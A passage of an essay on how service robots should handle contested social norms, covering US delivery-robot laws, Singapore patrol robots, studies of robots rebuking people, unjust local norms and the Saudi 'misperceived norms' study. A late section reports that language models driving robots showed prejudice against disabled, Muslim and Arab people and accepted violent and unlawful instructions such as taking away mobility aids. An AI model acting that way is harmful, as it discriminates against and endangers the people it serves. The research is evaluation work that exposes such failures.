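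These laws tend to treat a robot as a pedestrian that must defer to all other pedestrians. The Florida Senate's *Personal delivery devices and mobile carriers* (2025) gives robots the rights and duties of pedestrians, except that they must yield to people on foot and not unreasonably interfere with them. The New Hampshire General Court's *Personal Delivery Devices and Mobile Carriers* uses almost the same words. Iowa also forbids robots to obstruct anyone's right of way, which matters because a robot that freezes in front of someone has arguably yielded but is still in her way. A company that programmed its robots never to yield on pavements would break the law in any of these states.

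States differ much more over what a city may add. Georgia has one of the strictest forms of pre-emption, in which a state law prevents cities from making their own rules on a subject. The Georgia General Assembly's *HB 1009*, from 2022, bars local rules on how the robots operate or which pavements they use. But a city may ban the robots at night, on the grounds of schools and hospitals, and on pavements beside stadiums and government buildings. It may also write rules for an area of up to seven linear miles, provided they are no more restrictive than the state's. The same clause appears in the state code as published by FindLaw.

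HB 1009 set a 4 mph limit on pavements. In 2026 both houses of the Georgia General Assembly passed *House Bill 986*, which raises the limit to 7 mph. The clause on local powers would prevent a Georgia city from keeping the 4 mph limit.

Pennsylvania allows robots to travel at up to 12 mph in pedestrian areas, faster than most people can run for long, according to the state transport department's *Apply to Operate a Personal Delivery Device*. FindLaw's *Pennsylvania Statutes Title 75 Pa.C.S.A. Vehicles § 8517. Local regulation* lets a municipality ban the robots from a particular place only if it finds, after consulting the company, that they would be a hazard there. Iowa has a similar exception for safety hazards. The Arizona Legislature's *Local authority regulations; peace officers* lets cities close zones to the robots, either entirely or at certain hours, to protect public health and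 safety.

Other states leave cities more power. A 2019 text from the Florida House of Representatives allows the robots on pavements but lets cities and counties regulate their safe operation. Tennessee's 2026 law lets local governments ban them, according to KANW's *Delivery company DoorDash wants to roll out robots on New Mexico roads* (2026).

DoorDash, a delivery company, asked New Mexico legislators in July 2026 for a law that would stop local governments from adding taxes, fees or rules, except for public safety. Linda Trujillo, a state senator, called this a "huge red flag". A company representative replied that DoorDash was not trying to "sidestep" local governments. The case for uniform rules is reasonable, since a robot with a range of a few miles may cross a city boundary, and pedestrians benefit if robots behave the same way on both sides. But pavements vary in width and crowding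 from one street to the next, and the people who use them know these conditions better than state legislators do.

State pre-emption also limits how far a local majority can restrict robots. In Chicago's 1st Ward, a survey of residents led an alderman to refuse an expansion of the robots' service. A Georgia city with the same survey results could have barred the robots only at night and near a few kinds of building.

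### Permits and petitions in 2025 and 2026

In Glendale, California, the robots arrived before the council had decided anything. Ardy Kassakhian, a councillor, complained in a June 2026 article from MyJoyOnline that "no one asked us for permission to use the sidewalks". In September the council approved a one-year trial, though Kassakhian, by then mayor, voted against it. Butcher, in *Privacy Issues and Flock Cameras*, reports that two companies may each run 30 robots once they have agreed on rules with the city. The city can cancel the agreements at 30 days' notice without showing that a company did anything wrong, so the companies have a continuing reason to care what residents think.

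San José let delivery robot companies start operating before its rules were ready. In August 2026 Coco Robotics had 20 robots delivering meals downtown, and Serve had recently joined it, both under informal understandings with the city, according to World Journal's *法規研議中 聖荷西擬允許送貨機器人上路 引發公共安全爭議*. City staff were still drafting rules that would require permits, insurance and a promise to cover the city's legal costs. Officials described this as a learning phase. They will probably learn more from real robots than from a consultation, but in the meantime pedestrians are part of a trial that has no written rules.

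Before any robots arrive, the city council of St. Petersburg, Florida, plans to examine the limits of its authority, according to FOX 13's *St. Petersburg City Council considers autonomous food delivery robots*.

A petition to suspend Chicago's trial had over 800 signatures in autumn 2025 and about 4,400 by June 2026. CBS News' *Video of Coco delivery robot swarm in Lincoln Park goes viral* reports that residents complained of blocked pavements in September, after a video of a cluster of Coco robots spread online. The signatures come from well under 1% of the city's population, and the petition didn't count people who don't mind the robots, so it shows strong feeling but not majority opposition. But the trial ends in May 2027 unless the council acts, so the companies will have to persuade the council to keep the robots, whereas a permanent permit would leave opponents to seek their removal.

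In Britain, the campaign group Living Streets called for a ban on pavement robots in October 2026, citing YouGov polling, according to Business Matters' *Living Streets calls for ban on delivery robots as trials spread* (2026).

### An order of precedence

A robot could handle these conflicts by ranking the sources of its instructions:

1. law and safety
2. access for disabled people
3. house rules, if the operator owns the place
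4. the norms of the community

The robot works down the list, ruling out some actions at each level. If several actions remain after all four levels, it takes the fastest.

Only what the law requires or forbids should take priority over other norms. A law that permits 7 mph doesn't oblige a robot to go that fast, so the robot can still slow down where local people expect it to. If permissions took priority too, a company could help write a permissive state law and then cite it against the neighbourhood.

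The order works well on a pavement. The robot yields because the law requires it and keeps ramps clear for access. The company doesn't own the pavement, so nothing applies at the third level, and local norms decide the rest, such as whether the robot should avoid a school gate at home time.

In the hospital, the patient on the trolley goes first for safety, and a man on crutches keeps his path for access. A healthy visitor has to step aside for the robot, even if most visitors think machines should give way to people. This rule is sensible when the robot is carrying blood, but hard to defend when it is carrying clean sheets. In the hotel, the robot approaches the man who wants to be alone. This is a little unkind, but he can send it away, and a hotel that annoys its guests will lose some of them.

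Ranking an operator's instructions above the public's norms can give a poor result. Suppose an airport tells a robot to clean the floor in front of a café now, while people are queuing there. Driving through the queue breaks no law, and if everyone can step aside easily, it injures nobody and denies nobody access. Because the airport runs the building, its instruction outranks the norm against cutting through a queue, so the robot drives through. Yet the floor could wait until the queue had gone, and the airport itself would probably prefer that.

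Unlike hotel guests, the passengers also can't go elsewhere, because they have been through security and have a plane to catch. Much of the case for letting owners set the rules depends on people being able to leave, and hospital patients and care-home residents often can't leave either.

A better version would therefore swap the last two levels wherever people can't easily leave. The airport robot would go round the queue and come back later. The hospital robot would still hurry past visitors with urgent blood, because that counts as safety, but it would wait for them when carrying sheets. The swap makes the order harder to apply, since someone has to judge how free people are to leave. The customers of a town's only pharmacy could drive 40 miles to another one, but they could reasonably object if the owner told them to do that because they disliked his robot.

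## Robots that enforce contested norms

An airport robot that goes round a queue is following a norm. It would be enforcing the norm if it acted against a passenger who pushed in. It could remind everyone nearby that there is a queue, rebuke the passenger, report him to staff, or refuse to serve him.

When a robot follows a norm, it mostly affects the operator, whose robot loses a little time, but enforcing a norm can embarrass a passenger, get him fined or make him miss a flight. That may be fair if he accepts that he should have queued. It is harder to justify against a family eating lunch on the floor by the gate, because they may see nothing wrong with it.

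Recognition errors also matter more. A robot that follows a norm clumsily gets in someone's way, while one that misidentifies an offender accuses an innocent person. If offences are rare, this happens often even with good software. Suppose 2% of the groups a patrol robot passes are breaking a rule. The robot detects 90% of those groups but also flags 5% of the others. The share of its warnings that are correct is

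(0.02 × 0.9) ÷ (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 27%

The robot judges 95% of groups correctly, yet nearly three-quarters of its warnings go to people who have done nothing wrong. Fixed sensors also produce false positives. Singapore's Ministry of Education (2025) reports that some schools tried vape detectors but did not extend their use for this reason.

### Patrols in Singapore

In May 2020 Singapore's parks board began a two-week trial of Spot, a four-legged robot, in Bishan-Ang Mo Kio Park. According to the government's announcement, *NParks And SNDGG Trial SPOT Robot For Safe Distancing Operations* (2020), staff controlled Spot remotely along a three-kilometre stretch at off-peak hours, with at least one parks officer beside it. Its cameras estimated how many people were in the park but could not recognise individuals. Spot could not accuse the wrong person because it addressed everyone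 with the same recording, which asked visitors to "please stand at least one metre apart", as Seasia's *Watch robot dog enforces social distancing in Singapore park* (2020) reports.

Xavier, a wheeled robot, did more. Its developer was the Home Team Science and Technology Agency, a government agency known as HTX. For three weeks from 5 September 2021, two Xaviers patrolled Toa Payoh Central, a busy residential and shopping district. HTX (2021) listed five "undesirable social behaviours" for them to detect:

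- smoking in prohibited areas
- illegal hawking
- improperly parked bicycles
- gatherings of more than five people, which broke the pandemic rules at the time
- motorised devices and motorcycles on footpaths

When Xavier detected one of these behaviours, it alerted a control centre and displayed a message. Officers could also speak to people through an intercom or play recorded warnings. A spokesperson told NDTV that the agency would not use the robots for law enforcement during the trial. But a transport official hoped the robots would identify where officers should concentrate enforcement, so Xavier was already reporting behaviour as well as reminding people of the rules.

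Some of these behaviours were more contested than others. Few people would defend riding a motorcycle on a footpath, but an illegal hawker may be earning her living, and her customers evidently don't object. A law against something does not prove that the community disapproves of it. The software's errors could also affect people who have little choice about how they behave, for example if it mistook a disabled resident's mobility scooter for a banned vehicle.

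CBS News' *Singapore trials patrol robots to warn people of "undesirable" behavior* describes how a patrol robot, Xavier, stopped in front of elderly residents watching a chess match and loudly told them to keep a metre apart and stay in groups of five. A passer-by said the robot reminded her of Robocop, and a digital rights activist said such devices made people feel they had to watch what they said and did. An engineer quoted by Euronews (2021) approved, because there would be footage if anything happened. The Pride's *Why does Singapore need robots to remind us to be civic-minded?* was also fairly favourable, though it noted that such a robot is only as effective as people's reactions to it. These few quotations don't show what most residents thought.

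Singapore later deployed more police robots, two of which began patrolling Terminal 4 of Changi Airport in April 2023. They are about 1.7 metres tall and can enforce a cordon or warn bystanders before officers arrive (The Star, *Police robots to be deployed across Singapore*, 2023). The same article reports that more than five years of trials and small deployments had confirmed the robots' viability, which is a lower standard than showing that they improved people's behaviour. In July 2025 the police began testing GIBSON, a patrol robot that officers can also ride (Singapore Police Force, *GIBSON the robotic platform transforming policing at Changi Airport*, 2025). The government plans to have humanoid robots working alongside officers by 2028 (Sun, *AI humanoid robots to be deployed with Home Team officers by 2028*, 2026).

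### Cookies and a cathedral

Small robots that object to people's behaviour don't always have much authority. *Too good to be true* (2024) describes experiments in which a Nao robot or a person offered passers-by free gifts. Nobody stole from the person, but 21 people took cookies from the robot without permission. Nine touched it, and eight of those repeatedly pressed its power button. The robot told them not to touch it or not to take a cookie without its permission. Two people quickly walked away. Most of the others were amused and touched the robot more, until the experimenters came over and told them to stop.

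Hardly anyone thinks stealing is acceptable, so the robot was enforcing a norm that these people probably shared. It would presumably have had even less success with a norm they rejected.

Excluding people can provoke them too. A robot in a cathedral ended conversations with visitors who repeatedly went off topic, a feature its designers had agreed on with the people involved in the project. *Observations of atypical users from a pilot deployment* (2025) reports that when the robot ended a conversation with one group, a visitor called it a whore. The robot had a female-sounding voice, which may have prompted the insult as much as the refusal did.

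### A robot's reply to sexist abuse

In *Norm-Breaking Responses to Sexist Abuse*, Winkle, Jackson and colleagues (2022) provide the best cross-cultural evidence on robots that object to what people say. They recruited 82 people in Sweden, 66 in the United States and 77 in Japan, all from universities. Each participant watched a video in which Sara, a female-looking robot, encouraged two young people to study robotics and said the future was too important to leave to men. A male student told it to shut up, called it an idiot and said girls should be in the kitchen.

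Each participant then saw Sara refuse to respond, give a reason ("gender balanced teams make better robots"), or call the student an idiot and say it wouldn't want to work with him anyway. Participants rated Sara's credibility on 11 items and rated how successful it would be at attracting students. Before and after the video, they answered questions about their interest in robotics and their attitudes to girls in computer science.

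Sara was more credible when it gave a reason than when it refused to respond. The data were about eight times more likely if the two replies differed in credibility than if they didn't. The study also found substantial evidence that the effect of the reply did not depend on the country or the participant's gender, although Japanese participants were the most likely to think that girls find computer science harder than boys do. In an earlier study of Swedish pupils, described in *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2023), giving a reason increased the robot's credibility only among girls.

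The result for the insult was inconclusive, although the paper's discussion treats the reasoned reply as more credible than the insult too. None of the replies meaningfully changed participants' attitudes, their interest in robotics, or how well they thought the robot would attract students.

The countries differed more on how Sara should respond to such abuse in general. Participants chose from four options: avoid the subject, show empathy without apologising, show empathy and apologise, or counterattack.

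| Country | Empathy, no apology: men | Empathy, no apology: women | Empathy and apology: men | Empathy and apology: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 55% | 70% | 10% | 0% |
| United States | 63% | 82% | 8% | 0% |
| Japan | 43% | 57% | 29% | 24% |

Empathy without an apology ranked first in every country. Counterattacking ranked second in Sweden and the United States but last in Japan, where 9% of men and 7% of women chose it. The evidence for a difference between countries came mainly from women's responses.

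A company could therefore use the same basic reply in all three countries, but would be wise to leave out the insult in Japan. The apology is harder to decide on. It was fairly popular in Japan, but Winkle and colleagues object that a female-seeming robot that apologises for being abused reinforces the idea that women should put up with abuse. The list of options didn't include giving a reason, the reply that had worked best in the videos.

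Differences between the groups limit the comparison. The Americans were more likely to study engineering or computer science, and the Japanese were more likely to study social sciences. About 68% of the Swedes had already heard the slogan about the future, compared with 19% of the Japanese. The Japanese participants read subtitles under a video of Western actors. Participants also watched someone else get the reply, so the study doesn't show how the student himself would have reacted.

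### Influence without a rebuke

A robot can also affect norms when it is not intended to enforce them. *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality* (2022) cites research by Jackson and Williams as evidence that robots influence people's moral norms, and Winkle and colleagues warn that a robot may make abuse seem normal by failing to address it. Even a clarifying question could have this effect. If a care worker tells a robot to film a resident secretly and the robot asks which camera to use, its question implies that secret filming is acceptable.

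A robot's good conduct can also have unexpected effects. Winkle and colleagues describe a Japanese experiment in which people were less inclined to litter after watching a person clean up litter. But watching a robot do it made them feel less guilty about littering, perhaps because they concluded that cleaning up was now the robot's job.

One response is for robots to object openly. Qin Zhu and colleagues defend this on Confucian grounds. They argue that a rebuke gives people a chance to reflect and cultivate their own virtue, so a robot should sometimes deliver one even if it is impolite. *Hidden Complexities* likewise recommends that robots reject unethical commands and call out violations, in proportion to their seriousness.

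This case is strong when someone has fallen short of a norm he accepts. When the norm is in dispute, he may have already reflected and reached a different conclusion. It is also hard to define a proportionate rebuke, because the two sides disagree about how serious the violation is. A moderate rebuke based on their average rating would seem unjustified to one side and too weak to the other.

Winkle and colleagues cite an American study in which people found it more acceptable for a male-seeming robot to refuse a command than for a female-seeming one. Designers could therefore make a robot's refusals more acceptable by giving it a male voice, but this would exploit a prejudice.

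### Responses to violations in 57 societies

Communities have norms about enforcement too, which researchers call metanorms. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2021), in *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies*, asked 22,863 people, mostly students, to rate possible responses to behaviour such as singing in a library or listening to music on headphones at a funeral. These were the averages, from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 5 (extremely appropriate):

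| Response | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 2.67 |
| Making an angry remark | 2.61 |
| Talking to someone else about the person | 2.40 |
| Avoiding the person in future | 2.02 |
| Physical confrontation | 1.80 |

The rating for physical confrontation comes from different scenarios, so it isn't directly comparable. The highest-rated response was doing nothing in 31 countries and an angry remark in the other 26. In 17 of those 31 countries, gossip was the highest-rated way to show disapproval.

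People in a country may approve of one sanction and disapprove of another. In richer countries, gossip was more acceptable, but physical confrontation and avoidance were less acceptable. Tightness scores correlated with approval of physical confrontation (0.50) but hardly at all with approval of an angry remark (−0.05). A designer therefore shouldn't assume that people in a strict society want to hear a robot tell others off. In a smaller study by Chen-Xia, Betancor and colleagues (2023), *Cultural variations in perceptions and reactions to social norm transgressions*, however, people in China exerted more social control over uncivil behaviour than people in Britain, so the type of behaviour and the way researchers ask about it probably matter.

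These responses only roughly match what a robot can do. A robot's polite reminder is milder than an angry remark. Reporting someone to the police resembles gossiping about them, since both involve telling a third party, but the police can impose a fine and a neighbour can't. People may also resent a remark from a machine when they would accept the same remark from a neighbour.

Eriksson and colleagues found that in nearly every country, the less appropriate people considered a behaviour, the more appropriate they considered it to respond with an angry remark (a correlation of −0.77 between the two ratings), gossip or avoidance. This finding comes from comparing behaviours within each country. If it also holds between groups in one town, people who see nothing wrong with an act will consider a rebuke for it wrong, and a robot that rebukes them to enforce another group's norms will break theirs.

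### A loud phone call

Suppose a woman in a hospital waiting room is on a video call with the speaker on, and half of the patients mind.

If the robot stays silent, it imposes nothing on her, and the patients can settle the matter themselves. People may see its silence as neutral, as some Americans did when Sara refused to respond. But if the robot usually comments on noise, patients who mind the call may take its silence as approval.

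The robot could ask whether she would like a quieter room. The question doesn't accuse her of anything, and her answer may show that the robot has misunderstood. For example, her sister might be translating the hospital's forms for her. The question works because it is about what she needs. Asking whether she wants the volume higher would help her disturb the others.

A private reminder could appear on a screen turned towards the visitor: "The hospital asks visitors to use headphones." The reminder is true even if patients disagree about the norm, because it only states the hospital's rule. In an experiment by Nilgar and colleagues, people taught by a robot preferred to receive criticism on a screen that others couldn't see.

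A public rebuke such as "You are disturbing everyone" would be false, since half of the patients don't mind. It would also embarrass her and encourage the patients who do mind to join in. If the robot has mistaken someone else's call for hers, a private message would briefly confuse her, but a public accusation would be hard to take back.

Disagreement over a norm can make even a mild response do more harm than good. Suppose that stopping a real violation benefits other people by 3 points, and an unwelcome private reminder harms its target by 1 point. If only 27% of reminders reach real offenders, as in the patrol example, the average benefit is 0.27 × 3 = 0.81 and the average harm is 0.73, so reminders do slightly more good than harm. If half of the real offenders reject the norm and resent the reminder too, the average harm rises to 0.87, which exceeds the benefit. A public rebuke that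 harmed its target by 9 points would do more harm than good in either case.

A local majority has a weaker claim to decide which norms a robot enforces on people than to decide how the robot itself behaves. If most patients want a quiet robot, the others lose very little, but if most want it to discipline talkative patients, the minority has to change its own conduct. Adapting the robot to each user is worse still, because a patient who hates noise could then have it discipline her neighbour for talking.

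The hospital could therefore limit the robot to general announcements, questions and private reminders while people dispute a norm. Reporting or excluding people makes more sense when there is serious danger, such as someone smoking beside an oxygen supply, and even then staff should check what the robot detected before acting on it. The woman should also be able to speak to a person through the robot, as people could through Xavier's intercom, because she can't explain to a recording why she needs the call.

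## Unjust norms with local support

A norm can harm somebody even when almost everybody a robot's designers survey supports it. Suppose the owner of a tea house tells his robot to serve men before women, a family tells its household robot not to answer the live-in domestic worker, and a town council tells its patrol robot to report couples who kiss in the park. Suppose also that most people surveyed in each place approve.

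### The argument for deference

Someone who thinks the robots should obey could argue as follows:

1. Norms belong to the communities that hold them, and there is no standard outside all communities to judge them by.
2. Outsiders, including the robot's manufacturer, therefore have no standing to overrule them.
3. So a robot should follow the norms of the community it serves.

The most developed support for this comes from *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024), written mainly by researchers at Google DeepMind. The paper treats a norm as whatever a community's habits of approval and disapproval encourage, so a norm exists only where people have those habits. It argues that a single standard of conduct for every AI system would have to suit too many audiences and would end up suiting none.

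They also support the second premise with an idea from the philosopher Michael Walzer. People absorb their culture's morality as a whole, and breaking a purely local custom feels as wrong to them as breaking a rule that every culture shares. A manufacturer's engineers may be certain that serving men first is wrong, but they would feel equally certain if their objection were only a custom of their own city.

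A manufacturer could reply that its customers would agree with it if they thought about the matter long enough. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) call this assumption the Axiom of Rational Convergence. They doubt it because many disagreements persist despite education, information and time to think. They would rather manage moral disagreement than resolve it. Their recommendations include letting communities customise the AI systems they use and dividing authority among users, developers, companies and governments.

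But neither paper supports unlimited deference. The earlier one concedes that people once considered slavery appropriate, and it leaves basic safety, ethical and legal safeguards to the company that supplies the underlying model. The later one lets communities set their own norms only "while respecting broader societal constraints". It rejects the charge of relativism, arguing that people can study and improve how a society settles its conflicts even if no single set of values is correct.

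That answer works best when the people a norm harms can make trouble. Leibo and colleagues care most about preventing destructive conflict, and a domestic worker who is afraid to complain doesn't cause any. In 2024 Leibo and colleagues added that a society has to keep the losers of its decisions engaged, which would count against ignoring her. But if nobody in the house listened to her, a manufacturer would struggle to learn that she felt excluded.

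### Testing the premises

The tea house raises a problem for the first premise, because the women belong to the community too. Suppose the regular customers are 50 men and 50 women, and 80% of the men and 30% of the women approve of serving men first. Support would be 80% in a survey of the men and 55% in a survey of everyone. Leaving the women out makes the norm look much more popular than it is, but a majority still approves when they are included.

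The survey can show that the norm exists, but not that the majority has the right to make the women bear its burden. The women who approve may have good reasons, but they can't waive the objections of the other 70%. Adapting to each customer doesn't help either, because serving one person first makes someone else wait.

In the household, the family could tell the manufacturer to mind its own business. But the domestic worker lives there. If she objects, the dispute is between two people in the house, and a manufacturer that takes her side isn't importing a complaint from abroad. The second premise also treats declining to help as if it were overruling. A robot that scolded the family would be trying to overrule them, but one that answers whoever speaks to it leaves them free to ignore her themselves. (It is also safer, since she may be the one who smells gas.)

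Even if the norm against kissing belongs to the town and outsiders may not overrule it, the patrol robot doesn't have to enforce it. A robot that defers to a community should also be as lenient as the people who live there. Passers-by often look away, and a neighbour may keep quiet because she knows that the girl's father is violent. A robot that reported every kiss it detected would make the norm far harsher than it had been. Eriksson and colleagues found that in many countries people consider doing nothing the most appropriate response to a violation.

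### What Saudi men believed about other men

Local support can also be weaker than people think. In pluralistic ignorance, most people privately hold one view but believe that most others hold the opposite, so they act against their own view. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, tested whether such misperception helped keep Saudi women from working outside the home. Husbands there commonly had the final say on whether their wives did so, and only 4% of young married men in a 2018 national survey had a wife who worked outside the home.

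The researchers recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh and put them in sessions of 30. The men in each session came from the same area, and on average each knew 15 of the other 29. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. But when the researchers rewarded them for guessing correctly how many others in the session had agreed, about three-quarters guessed too low.

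A random half of the men then learned the true number. Afterward, each man chose between an online gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching app. About 32% of the men who had learned the number chose the app, compared with 23% of those who had not. The whole increase came from men who had underestimated the others' support.

Three to five months later, the men answered questions by phone. Among those who had learned the number, about 16% said their wife had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the others. About 6% said she had been interviewed for one, compared with 1% of the others. The study was too small to tell whether more of the wives had found work.

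In a separate experiment, a survey company offered about 300 women a day's work, either phoning people from home or interviewing them in shopping malls for 20% more pay. Some of the women first learned that 82% of men in a national sample supported women working outside the home. This raised the share who chose the malls from 18% to 33%, and the share who turned up to work there from 15% to 26%.

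The men might have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. To check, Bursztyn and colleagues let half of the national sample of about 1,500 men hide their answers by reporting only how many statements on a list they agreed with. Some of the lists included the statement about women's work. The difference in average counts between lists with and without that statement implied that 80% of the men agreed with it, almost the same share as when men answered directly.

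This is a serious problem for robots that learn from norm reports. If people mostly rate what they think the shared norm is, as Strimling and colleagues argued, a survey in Riyadh could have recorded the men's mistaken beliefs about one another's views. A robot that followed that survey would have helped sustain a norm most of the men privately rejected. It could even reinforce the mistake, because customers who see a machine serve men first may assume its designers checked what people there want.

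Designers should ask people anonymously what they think of a norm and what they believe most others think of it. If the two answers differ widely, designers have good reason to leave the norm out of the robot.

But many unjust norms will pass this test. Agreeing that women should be allowed to work is also easier than helping one's own wife find a job. About two-thirds of the men who learned the true number still took the gift card, though some of their wives may not have wanted a job. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a survey of male and female students at King Saud University in Riyadh, largely replicated the underestimation but found markedly different patterns in answers about how women's work affects the family. Where most people sincerely support an unjust norm, publishing their views would only strengthen it.

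### Whether the maker is complicit

If the support is sincere, the manufacturer might say that it only supplies a machine, and that nobody blames a kettle maker for who gets the first cup. This argument is reasonable if the owner sends the robot from table to table and the robot doesn't identify who is sitting there. It is much less reasonable if the manufacturer provides a "men first" setting, because its engineers have to write software that sorts customers by sex.

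The manufacturer could also say that waiters would serve men first anyway. That reduces its responsibility for the tea robot, but not for the patrol robot, because without the robot nobody would have reported most of the couples. A manufacturer's share of the blame therefore depends on how much harm its robot adds and whether it designed the robot for that purpose. Refusing to sell robots in the town would avoid complicity, but it would deprive the women there of a useful machine.

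Leibo and colleagues discuss a similar case in which an extremist social network instructs its chatbot to deny the Holocaust. They ask whether the company that supplied the underlying model may prevent this or whether that would be an inappropriate use of its power. They conclude that the answer depends on the circumstances and the law.

### Four possible limits

A manufacturer that wants to refuse some local norms needs a way to decide which ones. It could rely on human rights, on local anti-discrimination law or on the consent of the people affected. It could also have the robot decline without comment:

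| Limit | Serving men first | Ignoring the worker | Reporting the couple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights | Unclear | Unclear unless she is in danger | Probably ruled out if they face arrest or violence |
| Local anti-discrimination law | Depends on the country | May not cover private homes | May not apply, and other laws may require a report |
| Consent | Ruled out if the women object | Ruled out if she can object safely | Ruled out |
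| Refusal without rebuke | The robot serves in order of arrival | The robot answers her | The robot sends no report |

Human rights are the best guide in grave cases because they have support in many countries and protect people whom a local majority would abandon. But they are too general to settle minor questions, such as who gets tea first, and a company that treated every discourtesy as a human rights violation would overrule many of a community's manners.

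Anti-discrimination law is more precise, and local people can change it, so a manufacturer that follows it can hardly be accused of exporting its values. But it protects people only as far as local legislators want it to. The order of precedence proposed earlier for operators' instructions puts the law first, so if the town made reporting couples compulsory, a robot using that order would report them. To prevent its robots from enforcing unjust laws, the manufacturer needs a limit that ranks above the law, or it has to keep them out of that job.

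Asking for consent lets the people who would bear the harm decide. This works well for norms about the order of service. But a domestic worker may not feel free to refuse. A robot that needed everyone's consent also couldn't enforce just norms such as the reporting of theft, because the thief wouldn't consent.

A robot can apply a limit by refusing without a rebuke, but the manufacturer still has to decide what it refuses. The robot might say, "I serve in order of arrival," without lecturing anyone on equality. This avoids most of the problems with robots that rebuke people, and the owner can still carry the tea himself. The refusal isn't neutral, since it helps one side, but it interferes much less than trying to reform the customers would.

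These limits work better together. The manufacturer could set a few fixed limits for serious harms, such as exposing people to violence or ignoring someone who needs help, and have the robot decline orders that breach them without comment. For lesser matters, it could follow local law and consult the people who stand to lose. Local norms could decide the rest, including greetings, distance and how formally the robot speaks.

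### The charge of exporting values

Leibo and colleagues would object that even minimal ethical limits carry the moral assumptions of the people who design them. In the tea house, for example, a European manufacturer might block "men first" as discrimination but offer "ladies first" as good manners. Its customers could fairly say that it was enforcing its own etiquette. Serving in order of arrival would at least treat the two customs alike.

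Deferring to local norms also involves moral assumptions. A manufacturer that programs its robot to obey the head of the household has decided that the domestic worker's view doesn't count, even if it describes the head's view as the community's.

The objection also assumes that the values behind a limit are foreign. Some of the women in the tea house want the same rule as the manufacturer, and they didn't get the idea from a foreign company. Even when an idea does come from abroad, the people it benefits may want it.

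The Saudi study suggests another answer. The conflict of values that outsiders saw came partly from men misjudging their neighbours' views, and learning one correct figure changed some men's behaviour. This is a reason to check whether a local norm reflects a deep commitment before treating it as one, though it isn't quite the convergence Leibo and colleagues doubt, because most of the men already agreed.

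The objection still counts against long lists of limits. A company that sells robots in forty countries can impose one office's opinions on millions of homes, far more power than any household or tea house has. The company should keep the list short, publish it and let people from the places affected challenge it. Leibo and colleagues suggest similar measures for AI systems in general, including disclosing the norms that designers deliberately build in and involving the public in deciding what communities may customise.

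### Discrimination that no community requested

A robot without such limits won't necessarily follow local norms, because the language model that controls it may have prejudices of its own. Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, tested two models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, using an existing method for choosing a robot's actions. The method gives the model a task and a list of options, and the robot takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability:

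chosen action = the option l with the highest p(l | i)

The researchers changed only the person in each task description, for example from "a German person" to "a blind person". The tasks included deciding how far to trust a co-worker, how close to stand, which facial expression to show and how great a security risk someone posed.

GPT-3.5 assigned low trust to blind and paralysed people, and chose a sad expression on meeting them. It predicted that a "gypsy" would have a dirty room but not that a Romani person would, although the two words refer to the same group. Mistral 7B chose disgust for Jewish, Muslim, Christian and Iraqi people and fear for Arabs. It rated Palestinian, Muslim and Middle Eastern people a high security risk with a probability of at least 0.7.

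GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers less often than Mistral 7B, but concentrated them on fewer groups. Azeem and colleagues measured how evenly each model spread its harmful answers, where 100% means every group was equally likely to receive them. GPT-3.5 scored 20% or less on several comparisons, while Mistral 7B never scored below 61%. A manufacturer that checked only the average rate of harmful answers could therefore choose the model whose harmful answers fall more heavily on particular groups.

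In other tests, which used freely worded requests, models accepted dangerous, violent and unlawful instructions, including instructions to take away people's mobility aids. A manufacturer therefore can't assume that a language model will refuse a plainly unjust order.

The tests used only text, without a physical robot, and the models are now several generations old, so the figures are weak evidence about current robots. The researchers also had to decide which answers were harmful. For instance, they counted standing far away as harmful, though some people prefer it.

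The method is still useful because a manufacturer can repeat it on any new model. The manufacturer can give the robot the same order with a man and then a woman at the table, or have the employer and then the domestic worker give the order, and see whether the robot acts differently. Some differences are justified, since a wheelchair user may need the robot to lower its tray. When the models ranked people for rescue, both tended to give low priority to socially dominant groups, and Azeem and colleagues considered this mostly reasonable because disasters often hit other groups harder. Testers should therefore ask the people concerned before deciding which differences meet a need and which only repeat a prejudice.

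## Generational differences and norms that change over time

The staff of a care home may know exactly what its residents expect of a robot this year. In ten years, most of the residents will be people who now live in their own homes, and someone will have to decide whether today's expectations apply to them.

### The same robot at different ages

Berridge, Zhou and colleagues surveyed 825 Americans aged 25 to 88 about robots that hold conversations (*Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among older adults*, 2023). Among those under 65, 42% thought such a robot would probably or definitely make them feel less lonely, compared with 24% of those aged 65 or over. The researchers also asked participants to imagine having dementia and a carer who let them believe the robot was human. About 36% of the younger group and 27% of the older group were at least somewhat comfortable with this.

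After the researchers adjusted for health, education and other characteristics, each extra year of age lowered the odds of a more favourable answer about loneliness by about 2%, or about a third over 20 years. The odds of being more comfortable with the deception fell by about 1% a year, but the evidence for this was weaker (p = .044). Confidence with computers made a bigger difference than age, and highly confident people had about twice the odds of being more comfortable with the deception. The participants belonged to an online research panel, so the results include few older people who avoid computers.

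In South Korea, the age gap was reversed. Yoo and Kim (2024), in *Preferences and Expectations for Home Robot Tasks*, asked 400 people how willing they would be to use a robot for 40 household tasks. People in their 50s and 60s were more willing than those in their 20s and 30s to use one for conversation (3.92 against 3.58 out of 5). For medicine reminders, the two groups hardly differed (4.29 against 4.17, p = .15). The paper doesn't report the standard deviation, but if it was about 1, the gap for conversation was about a third of a standard deviation.

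The two studies don't directly contradict each other. Many of the older Koreans would have counted as younger in the American study, and wanting a robot that talks is not the same as expecting it to cure loneliness. Neither question was about what a robot should do around other people, so both are only indirect evidence about norms.

Recording by robots is unpopular at most ages. In *Comfort and Data Sharing With Artificial Companion Robots Among an Online Cohort*, Berridge, Zhou and colleagues (2021) report that only 15% of 1,082 American survey respondents were at least somewhat comfortable with a companion robot recording their conversations. Younger people and men were more comfortable with the robots in general.

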